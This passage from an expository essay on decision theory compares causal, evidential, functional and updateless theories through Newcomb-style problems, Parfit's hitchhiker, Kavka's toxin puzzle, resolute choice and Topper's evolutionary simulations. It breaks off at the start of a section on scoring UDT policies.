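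But a predictor may already have examined the agent in May and worked out how it would rewrite itself in June. Nothing the agent does in June can affect what the predictor found in May. By the dominance argument, a clause that makes the later self two-box against this predictor is therefore worth $1,000 more than one that makes it one-box. So the agent adds an exception under which it takes both boxes if the predictor's information dates from before the rewrite.

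People often call the resulting agent "Son-of-CDT". As Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes it, the successor one-boxes if the predictor examined the successor itself, and two-boxes if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and deduced what successor it would produce. These are the average winnings with a predictor that is 99% accurate about every agent in the table:

| When the predictor examines the agent | Unmodified CDT agent | Successor | Agent that always one-boxes |
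|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 June | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Before 1 June, filling the boxes before 1 June | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Before 1 June, filling the boxes later from old records | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 |

The bottom row shows that what matters is whether the rewrite causally influenced the forecast, not when the predictor fills the boxes. The rewrite cannot affect a predictor that works only from its May records, even if it makes the forecast in August.

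The exception costs the agent $979,000 on average whenever it applies. A CDT agent can foresee this loss and will still write the exception, because it treats the May forecast as fixed while it compares the two clauses. If it reasoned that leaving out the exception would mean the predictor had foreseen a one-boxer, it would be reasoning as FDT does and would not have needed to rewrite itself.

Soares and Fallenstein put the result in general terms. At any time t, CDT recommends becoming an agent that from then on does whatever would have been best by a causal calculation made at t. This agent does well in predictor problems that begin after t and badly in those that began earlier.

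### Why the successor is not updateless

In some cases, the successor looks like an agent following updateless decision theory (UDT). Suppose a predictor examines it in July and then offers it two transparent boxes. The successor sees the million and leaves the extra $1,000 behind, because as of 1 June that policy had the best expected effects. But UDT has no such cutoff date. According to Arbital, UDT agents choose as if they controlled everything logically correlated with their choice, while the successor counts only the correlated things that its creation also causally affects.

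Soares and Fallenstein argue that problems that began in the past may not become rarer with time as one might expect them to, because anyone who holds a copy of the agent's original source code can create new ones. The agent could therefore keep losing money in them. In their Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher with such a copy can release a virus that will cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher obtains the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

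A CDT agent turns down the chance to rewrite itself. The researcher's forecast depends on what the original code would do when given that chance, which the agent regards as independent of its own choice. If the original code would lead to a rewrite, the researcher won't release the virus, whatever the agent does now. If it wouldn't, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and an agent that has made itself unable to pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent sure the virus is going to be released would pay $49 million to avoid being altered. The researcher can follow this reasoning too, and so releases the virus and collects the $100 million.

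Choosing policies instead of acts doesn't solve this. Soares and Fallenstein consider a variant of CDT that picks the policy with the best causal effects and then applies it to whatever it observes. This variant resists blackmail when the researcher's forecast depends causally on the policy, but it still pays in Retro Blackmail. To refuse, an agent must also treat its current reasoning as determining how its original code behaves. UDT does this, but the successor does not.

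A second rewrite wouldn't help either. According to Arbital, any agents the successor creates will keep the same cutoff, the moment when the original CDT agent first wrote the code. The successor has no reason to change it. With a later cutoff, it would two-box against predictors who examined it between the two rewrites, and with an earlier one, it would give up the $1,000 that, by its own standard, it gains by two-boxing against earlier predictors.

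### Theories that recommend their own replacement

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that a decision theory should be reflectively consistent, meaning that agents who follow it would not choose to replace it with another. Timeless decision theory is a forerunner of FDT, and its agents also one-box in Newcomb's problem. He argues that CDT and EDT agents able to modify themselves would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. If so, both theories fail the test by their own standards. This conclusion does not depend on assuming that one-boxing is rational.

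The idea of a self-recommending rule comes from Brian Skyrms, who raised a more limited version of this question in 1982. In the passage that Meacham quotes, Skyrms calls a sequence of decision problems a "world" and points out that choosing a decision rule for a world is itself a decision problem. A rule is self-recommending for a world if it selects itself when applied to that problem. CDT is self-recommending in a world of bets on the weather, but not in a world where predictors will examine the agent next year. Skyrms's definition applies to one world at a time, while Yudkowsky's demand covers a broad class of worlds.

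A decision theory can endorse itself without being a good theory. An agent that always picks the alphabetically first option will keep its rule when offered a choice between the alphabetical, causal and evidential rules. Son-of-CDT, the theory that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow, is also stable, since it would not rewrite itself again. Yet it still gets only $1,000 from most predictors who knew the original CDT agent.

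The demand also can't hold in every world. If an eccentric billionaire pays a fortune to anyone who gives up whatever decision theory they hold, then every theory will recommend its own replacement to an agent who wants money. Defenders of CDT think Newcomb's problem is like this. As Yudkowsky reports, they compare it to being paid a million dollars to believe that the sky is green. You might be wise to acquire the belief if you could, but that wouldn't make the sky green. The comparison shows that a theory can recommend its own replacement and still be correct. Yudkowsky's side needs to explain why a predictor who rewards one-boxing differs from a billionaire who rewards conversion, and their usual answer is that Newcomb's problem is fair. A more basic doubt is whether a one-boxing rule pays.

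### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz notes that committing to a rule in advance helps only if the agent meets the right predictors. In the problem Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, the boxes and options are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the original problem. She put a million in the opaque box if she found that the agent would two-box there, and left it empty if she found that the agent would one-box.

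Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including people who one-box in Newcomb's problem, because the demon's decision doesn't depend on what they do now. But those people will find the opaque box empty. The forum post *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* describes the same case as the "Inverse Newcomb's Problem" and adds up what each kind of agent earns by facing both problems once. With perfect predictors the totals are:

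| Rule for Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |

So if the two problems are equally common, the two-boxing rule is slightly better. To find where the balance tips, let q be the probability that the agent's next problem is Newcomb's problem, and 1 − q the probability that it is Newcomb's Revenge. The one-boxing rule is better when

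q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 > q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000

This simplifies to q > 1,000/1,999, or about 50.03%. The threshold is almost the same if both predictors are only 99% accurate.

A CDT agent rewriting itself on 1 June has to make this calculation too. The $990,000 in the table of examination dates is a reason to adopt a one-boxing rule only if the agent thinks predictors who reward one-boxers are at least slightly more likely than predictors who punish them. Schwarz sees no grounds for thinking so. Both problems are far-fetched, and without more information about the world nobody can say which an agent is more likely to face. The forum post goes further and treats them as equally likely, in which case two-boxers get $1,000 more in total across the two problems.

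That step is weak, because ignorance about which problem is more common doesn't show that they are exactly equally common. The comparison depends on a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point, so almost any real evidence will settle it.

### Trust and revenge

A commenter on Schwarz's post offers some evidence of this kind. People constantly decide whether to give someone money, power or a secret by judging what that person would do with it. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, because the trustworthy person gets the large benefit and forgoes the small extra gain from abusing it. Demons who reward people for being untrustworthy in other situations are rare. An agent that expects to live among people should therefore expect to meet problems like Newcomb's more often than such demons, and should adopt the one-boxing rule.

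There are exceptions, such as a criminal gang that may prefer recruits who would cheat a stranger. Still, the premise is plausible, and the reply needs only a tiny imbalance. Schwarz disputes the step from the premise to the rule. If people cared only about money, pleasure and years in prison, Newcomb-like problems might well be common. But real people also care about one another, their integrity and reputation, and punishing those who make unfair offers, so the problems they face are different.

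Schwarz develops the point in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a prisoner's dilemma between Twinky and her clone. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. Now suppose Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, so she wants to minimise the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years when Twinky also stays silent and ten when she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so CDT now recommends it. Similarly, someone too proud to give in to a blackmailer can follow CDT and still refuse to pay.

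For a world like ours, Schwarz would therefore build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation almost never arises. Caring about others is a good explanation of how people can be trustworthy without one-boxing rules, so the fact that trust is common doesn't by itself show that people need such rules. But Schwarz's proposal doesn't help a selfish agent whose goals are already fixed, since that agent still has to decide which rule to adopt.

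### What makes a problem fair

The other reply to Newcomb's Revenge is that it is an unfair test. Arbital's *Fair problem class* defines a class of problems as fair if agents' payoffs depend only on their choices and policies, not directly on the algorithm that produced them. For example, it is fair to pay $10 to anyone who chooses X, but unfair to pay only agents who chose X because it comes first in the alphabet.

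Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition because the predictor doesn't care why an agent one-boxes. But Newcomb's Revenge is also fair, since the demon considers only what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. To exclude it, Yudkowsky and Soares need the narrower condition they use for FDT, under which the outcome may depend only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour *in the dilemma at hand*.

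There is a principled reason for the narrower condition. A commenter on the forum post points out that Newcomb's problem can be fully described without mentioning any other problem, while its inverse has to refer to Newcomb's problem. If a test may reward what people would do in some other situation, anyone can invent a test that favours any theory. The commenter constructs a third problem, in which the predictor fills the opaque box for those who would one-box in Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this problem as well, but this time the one-boxers get $1,001,000.

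Schwarz finds the two original cases "completely analogous", because in each the demon favours agents with a certain disposition. Schwarz also asks what "depends on" means in the narrower condition. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means the kind of dependence causal theorists accept, then Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. FDT does better than its rivals across fair problems only on a reading of "depends" that favours FDT.

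Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* supports this complaint, perhaps unintentionally, by giving different theories different fair classes. For UDT, a problem is fair if the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any observation. For a timeless agent that updates, it is fair only if the payoff depends on what the agent does given the observation it actually made. Suppose the predictor in the transparent-boxes problem fills the large box based on what it predicts the agent would do on seeing that box full. An agent that finds the box empty is worse off because of what it would have done in a different situation, which is fair by UDT's standard and unfair by the other. One could add a class for CDT, containing the problems in which the payoff depends only on what the act causes. If fairness is defined separately for each theory, a theory's doing best in its own class is weak evidence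 in its favour.

It is also unclear where one problem ends and another begins. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent will face Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge, both with perfect predictors, and the agent knows this before the toss. If the whole setup counts as a single problem, it is fair even under the narrower condition, because the agent's average payoff depends only on its policy within that problem. Two-boxing in both cases averages $501,000, while one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and two-boxing in the Revenge averages $500,500. An agent that chose the best policy for the whole problem would therefore two-box even when the coin came up for Newcomb's problem.

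Another reply to the forum post similarly concludes that an FDT agent would two-box in the regular problem if it understood that it had to win the inverse problem and placed no value on winning the regular one. Newcomb's Revenge is therefore a strong objection to a fixed rule of always one-boxing. It is a weaker objection to a theory that tells agents to choose the best policy for the problems they expect, because that theory recommends one-boxing only when the best policy includes it.

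Even the narrower condition allows some problems in which timeless agents do worse than CDT agents. *Problematic Problems for TDT* looks for such problems, where the reward depends only on which boxes the agent takes, and not on its method or its choices elsewhere. In one, the predictor has simulated a timeless agent facing the same problem and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxed. A real timeless agent's choice will match the simulation, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent finds the same full box, takes both boxes, and gets $1,001,000.

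One can object that this problem names a decision theory. If the predictor simulated whichever agent was taking the test, the problem would turn back into Newcomb's problem and the CDT agent would be poor. That repair seems reasonable, but it changes the problem to suit the agent and wouldn't help anyone facing the original version. Fairness is useful for setting aside tests rigged against a particular theory, but it fails as a neutral standard for ranking CDT and FDT, because the two sides disagree about fairness for the same reason they disagree about Newcomb's problem.

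### Imposing a theory on everyone

Even without an agreed class of problems, one can still define what it means for a theory to do well in a single problem. Schwarz notes that the answer depends on the measure. If the contents of the boxes are held fixed, CDT agents always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The ranking can reverse if the measure also includes how an agent's rule affects what it finds in the boxes. An engineer deciding what sort of agent to build would want to include that effect.

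Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, turns the second idea into a formula. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can make everyone in a population follow a decision theory d, perhaps through education. The measure is E(U(d)), the average utility that would result. For Newcomb's problem it is:

E(U(d)) = x × P(two-box under d) + z × (1 − P(predicted to two-box under d))

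Here x is the small sum and z the large one. Sjölander assumes that the agents have correct beliefs and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to one-box, while CDT agents two-box. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. CDT then gains x and loses z × Δ, so it does better than EDT exactly when

Δ < x/z

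With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. If the population's decision theory completely determines the forecasts, Δ is 1 and EDT agents each get $999,000 more than CDT agents. If it has no effect, Δ is 0 and CDT agents each get $1,000 more.

Δ can't be inferred from a predictor's accuracy alone. Suppose nearly all old people one-box, nearly all young people two-box, and the predictor is 99% accurate just from people's ages. Teaching everyone EDT wouldn't change anyone's age, so the predictions would stay the same, and the people who switched to one-boxing would each give up $1,000 for nothing. If the predictor instead reads something that the new theory would alter, such as brain activity, and remains 99% accurate under either theory, Δ is 0.98. EDT then wins by $979,000, which is also what a CDT agent would pay on Monday to be bound.

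The result covers more than CDT and EDT, because Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats any two theories alike if they prescribe the same act for everyone. Every theory that always one-boxes therefore scores the same as EDT, and every theory that always two-boxes scores the same as CDT. A theory that randomises can beat both. Suppose it two-boxes with probability p, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p². The average payoff is highest when 2p, the rate at which the chance of a two-boxing forecast rises with p, equals x/z, which is 0.001. People should therefore two-box one time in 2,000, which would gain each of them an average of 25 cents over always one-boxing.

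Sjölander's measure specifies what it compares, unlike most claims that one theory "outperforms" another. But it isn't neutral, because it counts only what imposing a theory would *cause*. An evidential theorist could instead ask how much people earn on average given that they follow the theory, and by that standard one-boxers do better even when the predictor bases its predictions on age. Under the causal measure, the result also depends on when the reform happens. If the policy-maker acts after the predictors have examined everyone, Δ is 0 and teaching two-boxing is best. Similarly, a CDT agent rewriting itself on 1 June tells its successor to two-box against any predictor that examined it in May.

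## Keeping to a plan without being bound

Binding devices cost money, and few agents can rewrite their own decision rule. It would be simpler to make a plan and keep to it. Resolute choice means that an agent carries out its plan without being forced to, even if it would choose differently when deciding afresh. A resolute agent that decided on Monday to one-box does so on Wednesday, even though no contract stops it from taking both boxes and getting the extra $1,000.

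Meacham's argument about willpower implies that an agent like this has stopped following CDT. Defenders of resolute choice accept this, but they reject the usual assumption that a rational agent always picks whatever is best from the present moment on.

### A lift out of the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a problem in which that assumption can be fatal. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers it a lift into the city in exchange for $1,000, which the agent would withdraw on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If the driver leaves without the agent, the agent loses the equivalent of $1,000,000.

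Once the agent is in the city, CDT tells it to keep the money, because paying gains it nothing further. EDT agrees, because for someone already in the city, paying is just the bad news of being $1,000 poorer. An agent that knows this about itself can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave it behind. The averages are:

- An agent that would pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
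- An agent that would refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Adding $1,001,000 to each figure gives $990,010 and $11,000, the average payoffs in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem for agents who one-box and two-box, respectively, when they see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems are equivalent, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of the framing, or the thought of cheating someone who has just saved your life.

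### Three ways through a decision tree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* distinguishes naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. To compare all three, suppose the hitchhiker has another option: for $200, it can phone its bank from the desert and order a transfer to the driver on arrival, which it can't later cancel. Suppose also that the driver doesn't hear the call and still judges by the hitchhiker's face, but predicts what the hitchhiker will do, not merely whether its promise is sincere.

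A naive chooser assumes it can follow any path through the decision tree and starts along the best one, which here is to skip the phone call and pay in town. But once in town it reevaluates its options, and the best path from there is to keep the money, as the driver foresees.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards. It sees that once in town it would refuse to pay, so it rules out the path on which it pays without being bound. Its remaining options are staying unbound, at −$990,000, and making the call, at −$11,190, so it makes the call.

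A resolute chooser adopts the same plan as the naive one and then carries it out.

| Chooser | In the desert | In town | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to pay, makes no call | Refuses | −$990,000 |
| Sophisticated | Makes the call | The bank pays | −$11,190 |
| Resolute | Plans to pay, makes no call | Pays | −$10,990 |

The sophisticated chooser would pay up to $979,010 for that phone call, which the resolute chooser doesn't need because it keeps to its plan without being bound. If the phone has no signal, the sophisticated chooser does as badly as the naive one.

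The result depends on what the driver can detect. A driver who could detect only insincerity would usually rescue the naive chooser, who honestly believes it will pay but would keep the $1,000 once rescued. Its average would then be −$10,000, the best of all. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by assuming that their agents are smart enough to know what they will do in town.

The encyclopedia's example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows the sirens' song will make him want to stay on their island. His case doesn't distinguish sophisticated from resolute choice, because the song changes what he wants, whereas the hitchhiker has the same goals in the desert and in town.

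### A million dollars for an intention

Resolve appears to have little downside in the table because the table is based on the assumption that agents are capable of it. Kavka (1983) casts doubt on this assumption in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will get a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and you are free to change your mind after you receive it.

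Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars, but intending to drink it is hard because by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't affect that. If you plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, you don't intend to drink at all. At most, Kavka says, you "intend to intend to drink it". The contract rules out hypnosis, deliberate forgetting, and binding yourself with side bets or hired killers.

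Kavka's character remembers Newcomb's problem and looks for evidence that earlier winners were the ones who drank. But nobody has received the offer before or, in an alternative ending, past winners drank less often than past losers.

Unlike the driver, the scanner reads what you intend now, whatever you go on to do. This isolates a question that is less prominent in the hitchhiker problem, namely whether an agent can intend an act that it expects to have no reason to perform. Mele (1992) complains in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that commentators have mostly asked which intentions are rational, when the puzzle also raises hard questions about intending itself.

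Kavka thinks you can't form the intention to drink, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He takes intentions to be dispositions to act based on reasons for acting, rather than commands you could give yourself at midnight. The million-dollar reward gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so you have nothing to base the intention on. Similarly, a reward for believing something isn't evidence for it.

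### Gauthier's argument

The philosopher David Gauthier argues that you do have a reason to drink. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier supposes that a person's aim is for their life to go as well as possible. It is natural to assume that this aim supplies reasons directly, so that one simply compares how the available acts would affect one's life. Gauthier rejects this assumption. With the help of the list of premises in MacIntosh (2013), the argument runs roughly as follows:

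1. An act or intention is rational if the correct way of deliberating selects it.
2. The correct way of deliberating is the one that makes life go best for the person who follows it.
3. It is rational to intend an act only if one can expect that doing it will be rational.
4. Carrying out an intention is irrational if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. So forming such an intention is irrational too.
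5. But a rational person need not restrict themselves to acts that are best from the present moment on, because people who deliberate that way can miss large benefits.

The remaining test is to compare whole courses of action, and following through passes it in both the toxin and hitchhiker cases. If you intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, you end up sick but a millionaire, which is better than never having formed the intention. If the hitchhiker promises to pay the driver and then pays, it ends up alive and $1,000 poorer, when otherwise it would probably have died.

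Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, reaches the same verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that McClennen and Gauthier both hold that rationality means acting on the deliberative procedure that best serves one's concerns. Someone willing to stick to a plan that they did well to adopt gets the million, but someone whose procedure is to choose the act that best serves their concerns every time doesn't. On this view, drinking the toxin is rationally required.

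Premise 4 is needed because of an objection in Parfit (2001), *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, to a stronger principle that Gauthier once held, on which it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire. Suppose someone on your desert island keeps trying to enslave you by threatening to set off a bomb. You make yourself into a person who ignores threats, which is your best hope of staying free because the other islander can see what you are like. Then, in a momentary lapse, they threaten to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. On the stronger principle, it is rational to ignore the threat and die. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion but later revised his view.

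Under premise 4 you should hand over the coconut, because ignoring the threat would now leave you worse off than if you had never become a threat-ignorer. By the same test, someone who intended to drink the toxin but found no money in their account in the morning should pour it away. This makes resolve more sensible but weaker, because your disposition won't deter the other islander if they can see that you will give in whenever the threat is serious.

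Defenders of CDT can grant that resolute people do better and still deny that drinking is rational, just as they grant that people disposed to one-box do better. Gauthier can answer only by appealing to premise 1, that there is no separate standard for acts once we have found the best way to deliberate. The argument gives no independent support for that premise, and people who find it absurd to drink the toxin with the million already in the bank will treat this result as a reason to reject the premise.

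### Leaving a settled question closed

Another defence of resolve is based on ordinary planning. Michael Bratman argues that people have limited time and attention and need plans to achieve anything complicated, and that plans are useful only if people take them seriously. According to the encyclopedia's entry on dynamic choice, Bratman thinks there is rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. A planner should also consider how they will see things at the end and usually avoid changes they will regret.

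Keeping to a plan works well against temptation. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a person wears a device that delivers electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week they can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but they can never permanently go back down. They can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step looks worth taking, but the highest settings are excruciating. A person who picks a stopping point and later abandons it will regret having done so.

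The no-regret condition works less well for the toxin puzzle. Someone who takes the million and skips the drink has nothing to regret the next day, and neither does a selfish hitchhiker who keeps the $1,000, so the condition gives neither of them a reason to follow through. According to the encyclopedia, there is wide agreement that the self-torturer should stop somewhere, but not that one should drink the toxin.

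Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, develops the planning idea with a modern Ulysses, who is walking home from the office past a bar called the Sirens. He would rather go home, but he knows that when his friends call out to him he will prefer to join them. He could take another route, which Verbeek calls causal commitment. Verbeek claims that he can also commit himself rationally, just by deciding. The argument has four steps:

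1. People make mistakes when they decide at the last minute, so it is often rational to settle a question earlier.
2. Settling a question early helps only if the decision is stable, meaning that one doesn't reopen it without new information.
3. Ulysses learns nothing outside the bar that he hadn't expected when he decided.
4. So he has no reason to reconsider, and his earlier decision makes it rational to walk on.

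Verbeek distinguishes this from Scott Shapiro's view that a genuine decision makes the other option unavailable. Such a decision would prevent weakness of will, but this explains why Ulysses *can't* go into the bar, and we need to explain why he shouldn't.

The hitchhiker satisfies the third step, since it learns nothing surprising on the way to town, but not the first. Ulysses distrusts the judgment he will make while his friends are shouting at him, whereas the hitchhiker will be perfectly able to compare paying $1,000 with paying nothing when it reaches town. Verbeek says that commitment is unnecessary without such a reason for distrust. For example, an 11-year-old boy who finds girls "yucky", but expects to change his mind in a few years, shouldn't commit himself now to avoiding them.

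Verbeek also needs to explain how a decision can create a reason. If it could, people could apparently give themselves reasons for anything just by deciding to do it, an objection known as bootstrapping. John Broome avoids the problem by saying that a decision creates no reason, only a requirement either to carry it out or to give it up. Once in town, the hitchhiker could meet that requirement by giving up the decision. Verbeek replies that some decisions do create reasons. A mother with one treat and two equally deserving children decides that Peter will get it if a coin lands heads and Jane if it lands tails. The coin lands tails, and because of her decision, fairness now requires her to give the treat to Jane.

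That seems right about the mother, but her decision matters because she already cares about treating her children fairly. An agent that cares only about money and survival has no similar value that gives it a reason to keep to its plan. The planning arguments show that it is often rational not to reconsider, but not that a clear-headed agent should keep to a plan when it can see that dropping the plan is better for it.

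### Can a resolute agent act against its preferences?

Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even if one believes it conflicts with one's current preferences. Commitment can then look pointless, because an agent that prefers the planned act doesn't need it, and keeping it seems irrational for an agent that doesn't prefer the act.

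The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory raises this objection. Suppose the hitchhiker pays because it values keeping its word and would count a broken promise as a $5,000 loss. Paying then costs $1,000 and refusing costs $5,000, so CDT itself recommends paying. The agent is trustworthy but not resolute. The original payoffs were wrong, and sophisticated choice gives the right answer once we correct them. Suppose instead that the agent has counted everything it cares about and still prefers to keep the money. If it pays anyway, it is hard to say what this preference amounts to. Someone might reply that the agent isn't free to choose in town, but that changes the problem into one about binding.

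Kavka's story contains a similar exception. A promise to yourself might win you the million if you took pride in never releasing yourself from such promises, but Kavka stipulates that you don't.

Andreou and Verbeek reply that the objection relies on a questionable idea of preference. Jon Elster, for example, held that preferring one thing to another means choosing it when offered both, which makes it impossible by definition to choose against one's preferences. Andreou treats preferences as comparative evaluations, which people's choices needn't reveal, since someone may act out of habit or follow through on a plan without deliberating. On that view, the hitchhiker can judge that it would be better off keeping the $1,000 and still pay. In more recent work, Bratman instead suggests that the agent may be under rational pressure to change its preferences to fit the plan.

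The reply shows that resolute action is possible but leaves open whether it is rational. Bermúdez argues in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* that allowing for resoluteness creates a conflict between two functions of a theory of rationality, assessing what agents do and guiding their actions. In the hitchhiker's case, paying is part of the best overall course of action, but an agent at the cash machine wants to know what to do next.

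Andreou thinks this contrast may be partly an artefact of people's tendency to judge deliberative procedures as wholes but acts moment by moment. If we judge both as wholes, intending to drink and then drinking is better than doing neither, and the resolute procedure is also best. If we judge both moment by moment, drinking looks bad in the afternoon, and so does sticking with a procedure that prescribes it. The verdicts on the act and the procedure agree in both cases, which removes the appearance of paradox, but we still have to decide which way of judging should guide an agent in the afternoon.

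Gauthier can answer Kavka in a similar way. Both accept that a rational person can't intend an act they expect to have no reason to perform. Kavka concludes that you can't intend to drink, while Gauthier thinks you can if you are someone for whom the benefits of the whole course count as a reason. But this means you can't become resolute at midnight just because you need to be. If you still expect to choose in the afternoon by what is best at that point, you can't form the intention, however much you would like to.

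If Gauthier is right, many binding devices are unnecessary for agents who already deliberate in the resolute way. Andreou says that paying for a device in such cases may be "a needlessly roundabout route", useful mainly to people who are irrationally irresolute.

### Costless commitment

FDT is meant to give an agent the benefits of resolve without requiring a plan. An FDT agent pays the driver even if it formed no intention in the desert, because it treats the driver's forecast as depending on the same decision procedure it uses in town. It calculates that if it refused, it would have been left in the desert, so it doesn't regard paying as acting against its preferences.

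Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. A causal decision theorist will reject that step, because signing a binding contract in the desert causes the rescue and paying in town does not. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their argument gets its force from a separate argument that agents who behave this way end up with more utility.

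*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) calls this feature of FDT "costless commitment". A CDT agent has to pay to restrict its options, while an FDT agent facing an accurate predictor acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting and pays nothing extra. The driver in Topper's example is only 70% accurate, so an agent that would pay averages 0.7 × (−$1,000) + 0.3 × (−$1,000,000) = −$300,700, and one that would refuse averages −$700,000.

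The claim has a limit, because with these figures the driver misjudges an honest agent three times in ten and leaves it to die. A contract that the driver could read would remove that risk and reduce the loss to $1,000, so even an FDT agent should be willing to pay up to $299,700 for one. Topper says that costless commitment is a matter of degree and works better the more predictive power the other party has. A visible device can persuade a driver who reads faces too poorly to recognize the agent's resolve.

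### Letting decision theories compete

Topper tests FDT against CDT in simulated populations. In a typical set-up, 10,000 agents play a game 100 times per generation. The program then copies 1% of them, favouring high earners, and removes 1%, favouring low earners. It also gives 0.1% a random new type. Agents or predictors receive imperfect signals about the players before anyone acts.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. The population starts with equal numbers of three types: agents that always defect, which stand in for CDT; agents that always cooperate; and FDT agents. Each player sees a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents work out that they should cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation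 they average 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they eventually take over the population.

FDT agents also won in six runs with random payoffs. The signal had to be about 65% accurate, because at 60% or below FDT agents saw no benefit in cooperating and behaved like defectors. When CDT agents outnumbered FDT agents about nine to one at the start, FDT agents still came to dominate, but only with mutation switched on. Without mutation, the ratio barely changed.

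The second game is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Topper also treats as a model of the hitchhiker. If the large prize is H, the small one is L and the predictor's accuracy is p, the averages are:

- One-boxing on seeing both boxes full: p × H + (1 − p) × L
- Two-boxing: (1 − p) × (H + L) + p × L

One-boxing is therefore better when (2p − 1) × H is greater than p × L. With H = 10,000, L = 1,000 and a predictor that is 99% accurate, FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100. FDT spread so fast that it dominated within 200 generations even in a population that started with only CDT agents. With random prizes and accuracies, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs, and the lowest accuracy in those three was 68.9%. When one-boxing isn't better, FDT agents two-box and have no advantage.

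In the third game, players guess a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of random, CDT and FDT players, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly the target. Once the random players had nearly disappeared, CDT and FDT agents both guessed 0, so their shares settled at about 22% and 78%. Topper admits that this treatment of CDT is rather shallow, since the CDT agents ignore other CDT agents when they estimate the average. Topper also admits it is odd that FDT agents in the prisoner's dilemma defect on a false signal even when everyone in the population is an FDT agent.

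The hitchhiker result is the most relevant, and it nearly follows from the set-up. The predictor rewards agents that would one-box, and the program copies agents that earn more, so one-boxers multiply. A demon that punished one-boxers, as in Newcomb's Revenge, would reverse the outcome. Topper chose the friendlier predictor on the grounds that people can partly read one another's intentions and treat those who seem trustworthy better, which is plausible.

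A causal decision theorist can accept the results of all of Topper's simulations, though Topper hopes they will help settle what it means to be rational. An agent's type causes the signal it sends, so CDT also recommends creating agents of the paying type before the driver looks at them. The dispute is about what an agent should do once it is in town, and how fast each type reproduces doesn't bear on that. The simulations also leave out CDT agents that can buy a binding contract and resolute agents that follow Gauthier or McClennen. They show that agents who pay outcompete agents who refuse, but they don't compare FDT with the other ways of becoming an agent who pays.

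## Updateless decision theory and the best policy

Updateless decision theory (UDT) tells an agent to do whatever the best policy, judged by its prior, prescribes for what it now observes, even if it has never thought about the problem before. Unlike a CDT agent that rewrites itself, a UDT agent has no cutoff date, and unlike a resolute agent, it doesn't need to have a plan already. According to the UDT entry on LessWrong, the forum where the theory first appeared, such an agent behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make.

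### Scoring the policies

A UDT agent can find its act in five steps:

1. List the policies open to the agent.
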